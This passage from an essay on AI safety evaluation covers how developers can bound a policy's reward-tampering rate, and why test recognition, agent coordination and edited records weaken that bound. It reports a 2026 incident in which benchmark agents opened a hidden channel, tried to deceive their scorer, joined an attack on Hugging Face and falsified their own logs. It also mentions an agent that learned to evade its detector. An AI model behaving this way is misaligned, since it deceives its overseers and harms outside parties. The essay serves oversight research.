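To find out whether the policy tampers, a developer has to give it opportunities to tamper that differ from those in training. Some of the tasks should be impossible to complete honestly, because tampering is then most advantageous. The developer also needs a record of the policy's actions that the policy cannot alter.

Suppose the policy never tampers in n independent trials. If its true tampering rate in such trials is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate:

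(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Two examples show how much the bound depends on the number of trials:

- With 100 clean trials, the bound is about 3%. If the model later carried out 10,000 similar tasks a day, this would still be compatible with 300 cases of tampering a day.
- With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.1%, which would be compatible with ten cases a day. This is roughly the number of trials that the repaired argument needs for its figure of one in a thousand.

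The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, we would have at least a 95% chance of seeing some tampering. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what we believed before the test.

Repeated trials of one policy also provide little evidence about whether the training method is reliable. If a developer trains two policies and neither tampers, the exact formula with n = 2 gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the rate at which the method produces tampering policies. A method that produced them in three out of four training runs would still pass this test about 6% of the time.

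A model that can recognise tests weakens the bound further. Suppose it recognises a share q of the trials as tests and never tampers in those. Only the remaining (1 − q)n trials are informative, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − q)n)

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 trials as tests, only 300 are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the clean record gives no bound on what it does when it believes the situation is real. The share of trials it recognises is hard to measure, because a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

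Tests can also omit the conditions that cause failures, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and later restored limited access with more monitoring. The 3/n bound would not have covered these failures, however large n had been, because it applies only to the kinds of situation that the trials include.

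### Comparing, auditing and looking inside

A clean test result is more informative if the developer also gives the test to a matched policy whose training differed only in rewarding tampering. If only the matched policy tampers, the test can detect tampering and the incentive-free design probably explains the difference. If neither tampers, the tasks may be unsuitable, or both policies may have recognised the test. If both tamper at similar rates, removing the incentive has done little to reduce this kind of behaviour.

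Training a second copy of a leading model would be very expensive, and the developer would have to contain a model it had deliberately taught to tamper. A cheaper version would start from a checkpoint saved late in training and briefly train two branches from it. This would test the incentive's effect only in the last stage of training.

The history premise therefore needs a separate audit. Auditors would review the earlier rounds of reinforcement learning, check how each environment calculated reward, and look for episodes that rewarded tampering or similar gaming. They could start with episodes where reward was unexpectedly high. If they find rewarded tampering, the developer can't rely on the first half of the history premise and has to show that later training removed the habit. An audit of rewards can't show what the model learned by predicting text that describes cheating.

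Researchers can also inspect the model's internal mechanisms, which might show whether it represents the scoring process and uses that representation to choose its actions. They could look for internal signs that it has recognised a test, and see whether its behaviour changes when they suppress those signs. If it remained honest, its clean record would be stronger evidence. But failing to find a tendency to tamper inside a large network is weak evidence that there is none. Researchers can use the matched policy to check the inspection method. If the method can't tell a policy trained to tamper from an incentive-free one, a favourable result for the incentive-free policy is very weak evidence.

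### The Hugging Face incident

The most prominent recent case of AI agents trying to tamper with a scorer occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

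OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which they used largely to look for ways to deceive or tamper with the automated scorer. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check them. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

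METR's team had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and its data was missing some of the relevant activity. Therefore, the exact counts are less certain than the general finding that many agents tried to interfere with the scoring.

No training incentive for this behaviour seems to be publicly known. METR did not examine the earlier incidents from training, so its report does not show what training had rewarded. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI added controls during reinforcement learning to discourage reward hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI may have done this because it suspected its training was at fault, or only to be careful. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR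 wants such investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Until someone answers that question for this incident, the incident is not evidence that a tampering incentive causes tampering, or that tampering arises without one.

The incident still shows why it matters which stage an incentive claim covers. METR describes the runs as evaluations. If the scores did not feed back into training, interfering with the scorer earned no reward in the technical sense, so it was not reward tampering as defined here. In that case, a developer could truthfully have said that the evaluation contained no tampering incentive, even though hundreds of agents tried to interfere with it.

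It also undermines the assumption of independent trials. Once a few agents had started exchanging messages, others discovered the channel and joined in, and together they achieved things that METR thinks none could have managed alone. A bound calculated from agents tested one at a time doesn't apply to agents that can communicate. Agents also tried to falsify records, and a count of zero tampering means little if they can edit the evidence.

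### Safety cases for frontier models

The most capable models go through many stages of training, and developers publish little about most of these stages. Outside readers therefore usually cannot check the coverage, implementation or history premises behind a claim that such a model had no incentive to tamper. Even the developer may have difficulty checking them if earlier versions of the reward code are gone or nobody examined the environments carefully at the time.

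On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of its training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

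Several of the guidelines correspond to premises in the repaired argument. As described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include:

- using AI agents and manual review to clean up training data, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the tests
- tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress
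- hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it
- storing records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them

Finding and fixing flawed environments is patching in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. It can support the claim that we removed the tampering incentives we found, but not that there was no tampering incentive. Penalising an attempted exploit also works only when a grader notices the attempt, and REALab's penalised agent learned to avoid its detector. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the premise about conditions of use needs other evidence.

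A fuller account by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the safety case is challenged. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, in which they look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. After a serious incident, researchers are to look for its cause by removing suspected parts of the training or by resampling the model's behaviour. Removing parts of the training is close to comparing matched policies, because it shows whether the behaviour disappears when its supposed cause does.

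In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks that implementing them fully would be a large improvement on current practice. That seems reasonable. The dissenting report would be particularly useful for claims about absent incentives, since someone looking for an arrow missing from the diagram is more likely to find one than the person who drew the diagram.

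OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the containment. In a safety argument of this kind, an incentive-free design is one of several layers of protection. If the claim about the policy turns out to be false, the other layers may still limit the damage.

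Outside assessors have begun to examine the incentive claim separately. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
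3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions, which is broader than reward tampering. But the list is structured much like the repaired argument, because it combines the claim about incentives with separate evidence about how the model behaves in tests and in real use, and about whether anyone would notice misbehaviour. Goodfire, another of the four organisations, will analyse the models' internals.

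Apollo will have access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training, so it can examine part of the training history that outsiders can't see. It plans a separate report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. How well the work supports a claim about training incentives will depend on which stages and environments Apollo was able to examine, because a loophole in any of the others could have taught the model to tamper.
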